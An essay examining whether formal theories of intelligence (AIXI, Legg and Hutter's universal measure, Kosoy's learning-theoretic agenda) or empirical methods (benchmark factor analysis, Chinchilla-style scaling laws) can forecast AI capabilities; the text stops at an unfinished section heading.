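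In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) concede that AIXI has not been the main driver of modern AI. They are well placed to judge, since the fourteen authors include both Legg and Hutter. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't tell engineers how to build a modern combustion engine. The comparison is a little generous to AIXI, which gives developers no number for their hardware like the maximum efficiency that engineers can calculate for their engine using thermodynamics.

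Genewein and colleagues see a connection between Solomonoff's method and language models. A model with a lower pretraining loss can compress text into fewer bits. Solomonoff's method is the ideal form of compression, so they argue that pretraining a huge network on varied data is a limited approximation of it. Adding planning would give something like AIXI. They say this lends some support to the view that current methods can achieve a lot, but they call the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the connection.

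Even if Genewein and colleagues are right, the theory mostly explains why a method that developers had already found works as well as it does. They also note that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so the fair comparison is with a network's design and training procedure rather than with a trained model. Because AIXI is a theory of an ideal process, it offers little help in finding out what a particular trained model can do, and it has produced no forecasts of that kind.

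### A score for every agent

The universal intelligence measure turns AIXI's standard into a scale. The score of an agent π is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ)

V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. The sum covers all computable environments, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program for μ. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition.

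The measure ranks simple agents sensibly. The chess computer Deep Blue plays very well but does poorly in any other environment, so it scores below a basic program that keeps a table of which actions have earned reward. A program that remembers the last two rounds scores higher than one that remembers only the last. Legg and Hutter don't know where people would rank. They note that human brains are adapted to human senses, and suggest that some learning algorithms might outscore people on average.

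A toy version with two environments shows how much the score depends on the weights. The first environment has a K of 2 bits and the second a K of 5 bits, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/32. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, while Agent B earns 0.6 and 1.0. Another reference machine may have a short program for the second environment and a long one for the first, which would swap the two complexities.

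| Reference machine | Score of agent A | Score of agent B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| K is 2 bits for the first environment and 5 for the second | 0.9/4 + 0.1/32 ≈ 0.228 | 0.6/4 + 1.0/32 ≈ 0.181 | A |
| K is 5 bits for the first environment and 2 for the second | 0.9/32 + 0.1/4 ≈ 0.053 | 0.6/32 + 1.0/4 ≈ 0.269 | B |

Neither agent behaves differently in the second row. The complexities changed by only three bits, which would hardly matter for a string of a million bits but changes a weight by a factor of eight. A few bits matter most for the environments with the shortest programs, which contribute most of the score.

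Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference machine affects much more than comparisons between agents with similar scores. For any computable way of behaving, including doing nothing at all, some reference machine gives a score as close to the maximum as you like. AIXI built with one reference machine can also score close to the minimum when it is scored with another.

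Their proof relies on what they call a dogmatic prior. To make AIXI press the left button forever, we choose a reference machine that puts about 99% of the weight on one peculiar environment. This environment behaves normally as long as the agent presses left, but gives no further reward once the agent does anything else. While AIXI keeps pressing left, this environment makes the same predictions as a normal one, so no observation can lower its weight. AIXI can expect at most about 1% of the maximum reward from doing anything else. As long as it expects more than that from pressing left, it will never try another action and find out that it was harmless.

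AIXI with a dogmatic prior can do very badly. For example, it can stick to a policy that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, when random guessing would get half of them right. Solomonoff's method doesn't have this problem, because a predictor sees the next bit whatever it predicted and so eventually corrects a bad prior. An agent sees only the results of the actions it took, so it may never correct its prior.

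It is difficult to state a rule that excludes dogmatic machines, even if they seem like tricks that nobody would use. One proposal, to accept only machines that can imitate an ordinary computer and be imitated by one using short programs, does not exclude the machine in the 99% example. That machine needs only 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs. An ordinary computer can imitate it with a short program too, because the program mainly has to describe the dogma, and "always press left" is short. The rule also requires somebody to choose the ordinary computer, which is itself a reference machine. Markus Müller instead looked for the machines that other machines imitate most easily, but the calculation turned out to have no solution.

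Making AIXI explore more would help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions one way to do this, Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and Hutter warn that exploring enough to overcome any prior can require actions that the agent expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. They conclude that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard but is a "relative theory" of intelligence, because its ratings of agents depend on the reference machine.

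This result weakens the measure more than the idea of an ideal agent. An ordinary programming language probably wouldn't give a good agent a low score, and an agent that does well in nearly every environment will score well on most reasonable machines. But the measure can't determine which of two similar systems is more intelligent. Legg and Hutter said they didn't intend it as a practical test. Nobody can calculate a language model's score, so the measure has produced no predictions about these models.

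### Limits on what anyone can calculate

AIXI can't run on any computer, however large. To find the shortest program that prints a string, you would need to try all the shorter programs. Some of those never stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which ones. K therefore can't be computed in general, which makes step 1 of AIXI's procedure impossible.

Computable agents can approach AIXI's score as closely as you like. Leike and Hutter prove this with a lookup table that stores what AIXI would do in every situation for a long enough time. The table exists as a mathematical object, but filling it in would require running AIXI. Genewein and colleagues report that some algorithms are also certain to get closer to AIXI with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need so much extra power for each small gain that they are of little practical use.

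In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, so no theory can supply the best possible program for every problem. For any program that solves such a problem, another solves it far faster on all but a finite number of inputs. Blum's speedup theorem gives only awkward support to Salamon and colleagues' suggestion that some processes have no shortcut, because the problems it describes always have a faster method.

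The physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility fits their point better. A process is irreducible if nobody can find its outcome without working through essentially every step. In his best-known example, Rule 30, each cell in a row is black or white, and its next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. When the row starts with a single black cell, the middle cell's successive colours look random, and Wolfram conjectures that there is no shortcut to finding the millionth one.

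Training a large network might be irreducible in this sense, but some of its features, such as pretraining loss, are still predictable. Similarly, the gas law gives a balloon's volume although nobody can follow every molecule inside. Neither Blum's theorem nor Wolfram's idea can show whether particular skills are predictable too, and neither has predicted anything about a particular AI system.

Genewein and colleagues list several further limits on any future superintelligence, including the speed of light and the energy needed to erase information. They acknowledge that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing.

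### Kosoy's attempt to repair the theory

Vanessa Kosoy argues that only a theory can show how far a trend will hold. Her own work starts from AIXI and tries to fix it. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) sets out the programme and its main problems.

One open problem is to find a universal prior that an agent with limited computing power could use. The known efficient learning methods mostly treat the world as a list of states, which works for a small board game. But a room with 30 objects that can each be in 10 conditions has 10³⁰ states, too many for an agent to ever visit. Limiting the running time of the programs in Solomonoff's prior makes the agent computable, but usually still far too slow.

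Kosoy therefore wants a "frugal" language for describing environments, one rich enough for the real world that still lets an agent find good plans quickly. One candidate describes large environments as combinations of separate parts and of processes at different timescales. For environments in this language, a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the description's length. As of 2023, nobody had proved that an agent could also learn such environments efficiently.

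Kosoy also wants guarantees about how much data an agent needs. AIXI does well on average over a huge collection of imaginary universes, but we live in only one. A more useful guarantee would limit the agent's regret, which is the reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the truth from the start. Kosoy takes people's success at tasks that evolution never selected them for as a hint that such a guarantee exists.

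Two simple examples show why no guarantee can cover everything:

- An agent faces two doors. One leads to a reward forever and the other to nothing forever, with no way back and no clue about which is which. No agent can be sure of low regret here. Kosoy calls such irreversible steps traps.
- An agent gets a reward for entering a 20-bit password. The environment has a short description, little more than the password itself, but there are over a million possible passwords, and the agent will need about half a million attempts on average.

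The password example shows that a simple world can still take very long to learn. A developer therefore could not predict how much training a task needs from a theory that measured only the task's simplicity.

The third problem is that an agent is smaller than its world, so none of its hypotheses will be exactly true. The difficulty is greatest when the world contains other agents. If Alice simulates Bob, who is simulating Alice, the simulation never ends. AIXI has a version of this problem too, because it considers only computable environments, and an environment containing another AIXI isn't computable.

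Kosoy's answer is infra-Bayesianism, which allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world, whereas an ordinary hypothesis assigns a probability to everything that might happen. When a hypothesis leaves some probabilities unspecified, the agent prepares for the worst case that the hypothesis allows.

The latest result applies this to slot machines. In Kosoy and Pathak (2026), *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, a learner chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs. A hypothesis might state only that the first machine pays at least 60 cents on average. An adversary is free to choose any payouts that fit the true hypothesis, and the learner doesn't know which hypothesis is true. Its regret over T rounds is:

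R = T × V* − (total reward the learner can expect)

V* is the best average reward that someone who knew the true hypothesis could guarantee against the worst adversary.

A simple version of the learner starts with a narrow, overly optimistic guess about which average outcomes the adversary can produce. It picks the option with the best worst case under this guess, plays it many times, and averages the results. If the average falls outside the guess, the learner widens the guess to correct it.

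A refined version runs in polynomial time, and its regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds, T. The average regret per round shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so cutting it to a tenth takes about a hundred times as many rounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, no learner can improve on this growth rate in the worst case. Earlier work had shown that this rate was possible for a larger class of problems, but gave no efficient method for reaching it.

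This is a precise statement about how much data a learner needs, and a real advance on AIXI, but it covers very little. The options and outcomes must form the mathematical equivalent of a ball, and the rewards and hypotheses must follow linear equations. Kosoy and Pathak prove that several small generalisations are NP-hard, which computer scientists treat as a sign that no efficient method exists. Alice and Bob's problem is still open too. One partial solution works only if all the agents share an imaginary device for predicting one another, as if a single designer had coordinated them.

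Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, studied learners that may give several answers at once. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the best learner makes either a constant number of mistakes over N rounds, about √N, or about N, depending on the class of hypotheses. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that predict the effects of only one recommended action in each situation. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares the infra-Bayesian approach with ordinary reinforcement learning and finds it better where the worst case matters most.

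Kosoy's programme has not predicted the behaviour of any AI system that people use. Kosoy suggests that neural networks such as transformers, the design behind today's language models, already learn according to the frugal prior, and this may be the programme's best chance of a connection to systems in use. If they do learn this way, finding that prior would help explain why they generalise. Kosoy leaves the theory of deep learning to others and worries that a breakthrough there could make AI more powerful.

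Progress may have been slow as much because of limited resources as because of the idea itself. In an undated funding request, *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy describes a team of two that had spent about $400,000 in a year. The request sought funding for a third researcher and raised nothing. But more staff might not solve the main difficulty, which is that nobody has yet described mathematically what makes the real world so much easier to learn than the worst case.

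### Definitions from physics and information theory

Other researchers start from physics or information instead of an ideal agent. Hochberg (2024), in *A Theory of Intelligences*, treats intelligence as the reduction of uncertainty on the way to a goal, and divides it into solving the immediate step and planning the sequence of steps. Both can be expressed in units of information, so in principle the same scale covers molecules, animals and AI. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six existing definitions and proposes a seventh, the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions. By Landauer's principle in physics, erasing one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, and Genewein and colleagues mention recent work that uses this principle to derive lower limits on the energy needed for intelligent computation.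 Such limits could rule out a machine that would need less energy than physics allows, but they could not show which skills a possible machine would have. Hochberg makes some testable predictions, but admits that the framework falls short of a readily testable theory built on first principles. None of these definitions has so far led to a forecast of what a particular AI system would be able to do.

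## The case that intelligence is too varied for one compact theory

Some researchers think real intelligence is too varied for a compact theory, so they doubt that more work will make formal theories useful for predicting real AI systems.

### Momentum and fitness

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Momentum has an exact equation, mass times velocity. Biologists can't do without the concept of fitness, but no equation gives a particular organism's fitness in terms of simpler traits. Ngo thought this was because fitness depends on so much. A beetle's fitness, for example, depends on its whole body, its genes and everything about the place where it lives.

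He suspected that intelligence was more like fitness. Brains are messy, and so are neural networks, the closest copy of intelligence that people have built. He accepted that humans do well at many tasks evolution never prepared them for, which Yudkowsky and Soares take as a sign of deep principles. But rabbits can also thrive on a continent where their ancestors never lived, and that doesn't make fitness any easier to describe with a compact theory.

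By 2020 Ngo preferred to frame the dispute as being about how much we can learn about actual AI systems from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence. This framing is better because it allows for AIXI being correct about an ideal agent but useless for forecasting. Similarly, the theory of falling in a vacuum predicts the motion of a steel ball dropped from a roof well, but that of a leaf very poorly. Nobody has yet shown whether a language model is more like the ball or the leaf.

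Abram Demski, a researcher at MIRI, replied that a theory would be worth having even if intelligence is a messy concept like fitness. The theory of evolution uses fitness and still explains the many similarities among animals. A sceptic answered that someone who wants to know how antidepressants work should study animals that take them, not the general theory of fitness. The sceptic also argued that people can only build complicated things on concepts that give very precise predictions. Demski pointed out that biologists have built on fitness, for example in the theory of kin selection, which explains why animals help their relatives.

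Kosoy rejected Ngo's description of fitness. It is the number of descendants that an organism or gene can expect to have, and biologists study it with mathematical models all the time. Suppose 10% of a population carries a gene variant, and carriers leave 1.1 offspring for every one that the others leave. The variant's share of the next generation will be:

(0.1 × 1.1) / (0.1 × 1.1 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 10.9%

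This works for both beetles and bacteria. Biologists don't need to know why the carriers do better, but they do need to measure the 1.1 first. A similar theory of intelligence would let a company work out what follows from a model's abilities, but not which abilities its next model would have.

Kosoy also appealed to Occam's razor. We expect a fairly simple theory of which continents are possible, but not a simple equation for the coastline of Africa, which is one arbitrary continent among all those on all planets. Kosoy argued that a particular brain is like Africa, while intelligence in general is even more fundamental than physics, since we need it to discover physics. Ngo replied that this doesn't make intelligence simple. Mathematics lets us analyse noughts and crosses, but is far more complicated than the game. Ngo's argument about Occam's razor was the stronger one, because the razor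 doesn't guarantee that any simple theory will fit. Kosoy's analogy is still a good reason not to infer from the complexity of one brain that no general theory exists.

Ngo has since changed his mind "dramatically" and now holds a view very close to the one he criticised. He has given few reasons. He says that researchers should treat sociology, ethics and related fields much more like physics, and he favours a broad study of intelligent agency that would include Turing's work on computation, Darwin's on evolution, and game theory. When someone asked for a full explanation, he could only link to the closest thing he had written, and he hasn't published a refutation of his earlier comparison.

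### Strange intelligence

A newer argument starts from the uneven abilities of AI systems. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and consider it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. They call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange" because AI mixes superhuman and subhuman abilities, and sometimes makes errors few people would, even in subjects where it excels.

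Chilson and Schwitzgebel use image classifiers, which label pictures, as one example. Researchers can make this software mislabel a photograph by altering it too slightly for people to notice. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that the software was responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer this interpretation to the critics' conclusion that the software had never learned the concepts at all. Humans fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a high score on an IQ test doesn't show that an AI has the other abilities that tend to go with such a score in people.

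Chilson and Schwitzgebel also think that nobody can rank all these systems on one scale without making arbitrary choices. To calculate a single score, you would have to list the kinds of task, decide how much each one counts, and combine the results. One set of choices might give a system 3.56, while another, equally plausible, would give it a very different score. Leike and Hutter's result about reference machines is a formal version of this problem. However, if one system beats another at every task, it comes out ahead whatever the weights. The weights only matter when abilities don't rise and fall together, and researchers can measure how often that happens.

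Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, describes AI as an "alien" intelligence in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). A language model can write a coherent short story and then fail in weird ways when asked about it. Mitchell suggests that it understands the story along one dimension but not another, and that deep understanding may just mean doing well along many dimensions. She also warns against treating a job as a list of tasks. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that AI would replace radiologists within five years. AI systems did beat doctors on radiology benchmarks, but there is now a shortage of radiologists.

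Some of this unevenness may be temporary. Mitchell says that she "never would've dreamed" how far developers could get by training on huge amounts of human language and images. In 2021 she said that AI couldn't transfer its skill to a new domain, but she now finds transfer hard to discuss because language models have trained on nearly everything. Some of the unevenness may also come from bad tests. In the abstract for a 2025 conference talk, *On the Science of “Alien Intelligences”*, she says that AI researchers have neglected sound experimental methods, which may partly explain why systems that beat people on benchmarks struggle with real tasks.

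People who call intelligence varied may mean any of three things:

- Intelligence is not a single quantity, so no scale can rank every system.
- Different kinds of intelligence have no principles in common.
- They do have common principles, but these are too complex for anyone to use.

A general theory of intelligence could succeed even if intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. Density, melting point and reactivity each put the chemical elements in a different order, but one theory of the atom explains all three. A general theory of intelligence faces a serious problem only if the common principles don't exist or nobody can use them. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that there is no single scale, but their own definition of intelligence covers humans, octopuses and software. Mitchell hopes that researchers will learn to explain what goes on inside AI systems and predict their mistakes,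 which suggests a belief that there is something general to find.

### The common factor in benchmark scores

Whether intelligence is a single quantity is partly an empirical question. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A single statistical factor, called the g factor, accounts for much of this correlation.

To look for something similar in AI, researchers make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They calculate how strongly each pair of benchmarks correlates, then find the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. If k benchmarks all correlate with one another at r, the share of the variation that this total captures is:

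share = [1 + (k − 1) × r] / k

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied this kind of analysis to a public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. The leaderboard listed 421 usable configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting, but only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, for which the formula gives 81%, close to the 79.4% Zhu found. The high percentage therefore adds little information beyond the average correlation.

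Three other studies found equally strong factors. *AGC-Bench* (2026) covers creative tasks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) uses widely reported benchmarks from the same leaderboard operator that Zhu used. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) uses benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, science and coding. The percentages aren't strictly comparable because the methods differ.

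| Study | Sample | Tests | Method | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 benchmarks | Principal component analysis | 79.4% |
| *AGC-Bench* | 83 models | 6 creative domains | One-factor extraction | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 models | 5 benchmarks | Principal component analysis | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models | 10 benchmarks | Principal axis factoring | 75% |

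Krakauer gives 40–60% as the typical figure for people, so on these tests language models look more like points on a single scale than humans do. In practice, this weakens Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument about weights, because almost any sensible weighting of such highly correlated scores will rank the models in a similar order.

Zhu's first factor doesn't show that the models have one underlying ability. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical pattern, from psychological g, a single capacity that would cause the pattern. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the pattern can arise without the capacity. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills, and each test draws on a random 80 of them. Any two tests will share about 64 skills, so their scores will correlate at about 64/80, or 0.8. With twelve such tests, the first factor would explain about 82% of the variance, slightly more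 than Zhu's, even though the example includes no general ability.

Model size is one rival explanation for a strong common factor. Bigger networks tend to do better at everything, so a table that mixes small and large models will show such a factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in one large set of results appeared to be a proxy for size. According to Zhu, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns removed the effect of size. Size therefore leaves much of the correlation unexplained.

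Companies mostly don't publish the size of their newest models, so Zhu used release dates as a substitute. Dates accounted for about half the variation in the first factor. When Zhu removed the effect of date and repeated the analysis with three factors, the first factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the true change could be anywhere from a rise of 5 points to a fall of 33. In Krakauer's smaller sample, removing the time trend cut the first factor's share from 90% to 77%. These adjustments may remove too much, because some of the improvement in newer models could be in a general ability.

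*AGC-Bench* tried to rule out the possibility that its creativity factor just measured reasoning. The factor remained after controlling for scores on a test of letter-string analogies. But this removes only what that one test measures, and the factor could still reflect the models' size or date.

Shared training data and developers' effort are harder to control for. Krakauer notes that language models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and that companies work to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks. A company with more money can improve its model's coding, science and mathematics together, even if the three are unrelated inside the model. An experiment would be more convincing than further correlations. Researchers could train identical networks, teach one of them a single extra skill, and see whether its other abilities improved.

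A single number also misses some of the structure in models' scores. Zhu tried to predict each model's score on benchmarks of paid professional or agentic work from its other scores. A simple average of those scores explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically clear with the methods that predicted best, although it reversed with another family of methods. How many factors researchers find depends partly on their rule for when to stop adding them. Zhu kept one under the rule used in that study, but mentions earlier studies that found three factors among 29 models and eight among 60.

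Krakauer goes further and claims that the common factor is declining as models specialise. It explained 92% of the variation among seven models from 2023 and early 2024, and 77% among seven from later in 2024, but groups of seven are too small to support much of a trend. Krakauer also found that after subtracting the common factor, the remaining correlations between the five benchmarks averaged −0.24, and took this as a sign that models gain one ability at the expense of another. But the subtraction alone would produce an average of about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. When five tests contribute about equally to a factor, what remains of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero, so a high remainder on one test means lower ones elsewhere. The remaining correlations of +0.59 between competition mathematics and advanced science, and +0.53 between simple arithmetic and coding, are more informative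 and suggest two groups of related abilities.

All these studies compare language models with one another, mostly on desk work. A strong factor among such similar systems is weak evidence that a crow, an octopus and a chatbot can be measured on the same scale.

### Measuring generality instead

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop looking for an underlying ability and measure generality directly. They define it as a model's average performance over a range of tasks:

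generality of M = average of f(M, t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(M, t) is the model's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q specifies how often each task comes up. They illustrate the idea with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer optimises for all three sports and succeeds. Another optimises only for handball and badminton, and the robot fails at polo. The third looks for an "athletic intelligence" behind all three sports and finds that no such thing can meet the sports' conflicting demands.

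The example isn't a fair test, because the successful robot trained for polo and the example assumes that the sports conflict. The definition also brings back the problem of weights. Legg and Hutter's measure is the same kind of weighted total, with simplicity in place of Q, and somebody has to choose Q too.

Dhar and colleagues add a second measure, which depends on how a model's successes are spread over easy and hard tasks. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. Model A solves everything up to 5 and nothing above it, while model B solves half the tasks at every level. Both average 50%, but A's failures are much easier to predict, and the formula rates A as twice as general. This rating is useful to anyone who has to rely on the model, but it means little without the average, because a model that solved only the very easiest tasks would be rated even higher. The measure also requires a single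 scale of difficulty for all tasks. Strange intelligence makes such a scale hard to find, because what is easy for a person may be hard for an AI.

Replacing the concept of intelligence with generality avoids a dispute about what explains test scores, but developers would still want to know why one training method produces more generality than another. A theory of intelligence is supposed to answer much the same question.

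### Whether there are common principles that anyone can use

The more radical pluralists deny that different forms of intelligence have anything in common. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025), in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, contrast them with realists, who think intelligence is one universal process that scientists can discover. Pluralists accept that mathematics can describe an ant's navigation or a person's planning, but they deny that a single framework can unify these descriptions, because each ability exists only for a particular kind of agent in a particular environment.

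Pluralists cite desert ants as an example. An ant in a featureless desert keeps track of the distance and direction it has walked. If it walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north, it can head straight back to the nest, 50 metres away. This method would do badly in a forest full of obstacles, where landmarks would work better. A realist would say that both methods are approximate solutions to the same problem, finding a good path under uncertainty. Pluralists reply that "path planning" is a category human observers impose on the ant.

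The example seems to me to favour the realists. Mice and the artificial networks that Miolane described also update their position from their own movement, and for all of them the task can be described as adding up distances and directions. This is only one shared problem, but it shows that a description can apply to very different agents without ignoring what matters about them.

Octopuses are a harder case because much of their neural processing takes place in their arms. A theory that assumed one central decision-maker would fit them badly. A realist can still treat the whole animal as one system that computes in several places, like a program running on many computers. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that pluralism has a problem too. If every successful adaptation counts as intelligent in its own context, then nearly every surviving species qualifies, and the word no longer helps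 distinguish between them.

Realists read scaling laws as progress towards universal intelligence, while pluralists read the same laws as improving performance on benchmarks that people chose. A smooth curve can't settle that disagreement. It would help to know whether researchers have used a principle found in one kind of system to correctly predict something new about a very different kind.

Common principles could also exist but be too complicated to use. One participant in the debate over Ngo's comparison gave the example of multiplying two tables of numbers, each with n rows and n columns. The school method takes about n^3 steps. A faster method takes about n^2.8 steps but is more complicated, and methods that take about n^2.4 steps are far more complicated. If intelligence is like this, the best ways of thinking may be too complicated for anyone to understand, even though a machine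 can find them by training.

Kosoy replied that mathematicians could still have a theory in that case. Either there is a best method that people can understand, or the methods get longer without limit as they get faster, and mathematicians could prove that instead. A theory of intelligence could similarly describe how performance depends on a program's length and the available computing power. This is a good defence of the claim that a theory exists, but developers would still have to build a system to learn what it could do, which is much of what they wanted a theory to tell them.

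## The case that measurement and trends can predict AI capabilities without a theory

Even if developers have to build a system to learn what it can do, they can build a small one first. Engineers who rely on measurement train small models, record the results and fit a formula, which they expect to give forecasts good enough to plan with. Life insurers work in a similar way. They set their prices using tables of the ages at which people died, and have never needed an accepted theory of ageing. This works only if their customers die at much the same rates as the people in the tables. Likewise, a developer's forecast works only if the next model resembles the earlier ones in the ways that matter.

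### Forecasting the loss

The best-known scaling law comes from Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, who trained hundreds of language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. Their formula of 2022 gives the pretraining loss L of a model with N weights after training on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

E is a floor that no amount of scaling can get below, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term shrinks as the model gets bigger, and the third shrinks as the training text gets longer. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a reanalysis named after the model that Hoffmann's team built, gives their constants in full:

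L(N, D) = 1.6934 + 406.4 / N^0.3392 + 410.7 / D^0.2849

These constants assume natural logarithms, so the loss comes out in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose a company trains a small model with 1 billion weights on 20 billion tokens. The formula gives:

1.693 + 0.360 + 0.477 ≈ 2.53

The company is thinking about a model with 100 times as many weights and 100 times as much text. This would take about 10,000 times as much computation, since the computation grows roughly with N × D. The formula predicts:

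1.693 + 0.075 + 0.129 ≈ 1.90

The perplexity would therefore fall from about 12.6 to 6.7. The company can also see where to spend extra money. Doubling the text would lower the large model's loss by a further 0.023, compared with only 0.016 for doubling its weights.

*Chinchilla Scaling* later refitted the formula to 240 of the original training runs and got a B of 2,085 instead of 411, with a standard error of 1,293. The other constants also changed, including the floor, which rose to 1.82. With the corrected constants, the small model's predicted loss is still 2.53, but the large model's is 1.96 instead of 1.90. The company could afford to check the small model, but the formulas differ on the large one, which is the one it wants to know about. The difference is only about a tenth of the predicted improvement, though, which many engineers would accept.

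Constants can be far less stable than this. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) fitted the same formula to models trained on Wikipedia, using two selections of model sizes and data amounts. The constant A was 239 with one and about 4.3 million with the other. If bigger test models always get proportionally more text, the fit can't separate the effect of size on the loss from the effect of text. Developers can avoid the problem by varying the two separately.

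They can also improve the formula. On one collection of training runs, *Skaling* (2026) found that the error of Hoffmann's formula was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. A modified formula roughly halved the error inside the range, but did only slightly better far outside it. With a smaller, L-shaped subset of the runs to learn from, the new formula's error far outside the range was about a sixth of the old one's. This is ordinary engineering progress, and nobody needed to know why the loss follows a power law to achieve it. (Some theorists are trying to derive the exponents from first principles.)

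### From loss to abilities

Customers pay for abilities such as answering questions or writing software, not for a lower loss, and these abilities are harder to predict from the loss than the loss is from scale. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described tasks on which models below a certain size did no better than chance while larger models did well, and they called these abilities emergent. If important abilities often appear this way, they can't be predicted by testing small models.

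Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring method could produce the jump. For example, a benchmark might give credit for a ten-token answer only if all ten tokens are right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, will then get the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of getting all ten right |
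|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Accuracy on single tokens (left column) could rise smoothly as models grow, while the score for whole answers (right column) stayed near zero and then jumped. On a benchmark of 100 questions, the model in the first row would usually score zero. A developer who recorded single-token accuracy could extrapolate it and use the result to calculate the score for whole answers.

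The reply holds for many forecasts, but not all. Real tokens aren't independent, because one early error in a long calculation can make every later step wrong. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) report in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* that changing the scoring method sometimes removes the jump, but that other abilities have remained "stubbornly emergent" in later work.

They also counted how often the forecasts work. An earlier project, by Samir Gadre and colleagues, had trained models on several collections of text and tested them on 46 tasks. In the good cases, performance followed a simple curve:

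score = a × e^(c × loss) + b

A developer can fit a, b and c on small models, use a scaling law to predict a large model's loss, and calculate its score from that loss. But Lourie and colleagues found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, went up and down, was too noisy to fit, showed no trend, or improved suddenly.

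Even the good cases depended on choices that seem minor, such as which text developers use to measure the loss. When Lourie and colleagues measured it on ordinary web pages, models trained on two different collections, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. When they measured it on computer code, the C4 models seemed much better at the same loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, switching from web pages to code reversed which collection looked better.

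They then compared ten of the tasks with results from a second project, which had tested models with 20 million to 1 billion weights. Three of the ten showed notably different trends. For example, CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean curve in the second project, which gave the models a different number of answer choices. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed a trend in Gadre's experiments but not in the second project, because the second project's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

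The BoolQ result makes the 39% less discouraging, because some tasks may only seem unpredictable until somebody collects enough data. The figure also comes from one set of fairly small models, and Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques may overcome the problem, as they did for neural networks, which were once notoriously difficult to train. But a company usually wants to know about a particular ability, such as finding security flaws, and it can't tell beforehand whether that ability is predictable. Lourie and colleagues advise developers to check each task before relying on a forecast. They also want a theory that explains why predictable scaling occurs and exactly when it doesn't.

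*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reviews later work and reaches a similar conclusion, that well-chosen scores reduce the irregularities without eliminating them. It also describes a more encouraging result from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found in 2025 that models trained on the same data with equal pretraining loss have about equal abilities, even if they differ in size, design or how they split text into tokens.

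This is a strong result because it holds across many changes that could have broken it. But the training data is one of the things companies most want to change. They also use much more reinforcement learning than before, which is how OpenAI's o3 could score far above GPT-4o with roughly the same pretraining loss. Developers can therefore forecast quite well if they keep the same training recipe, but much of the progress in AI has come from changing it.

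### Rating the demands of each task

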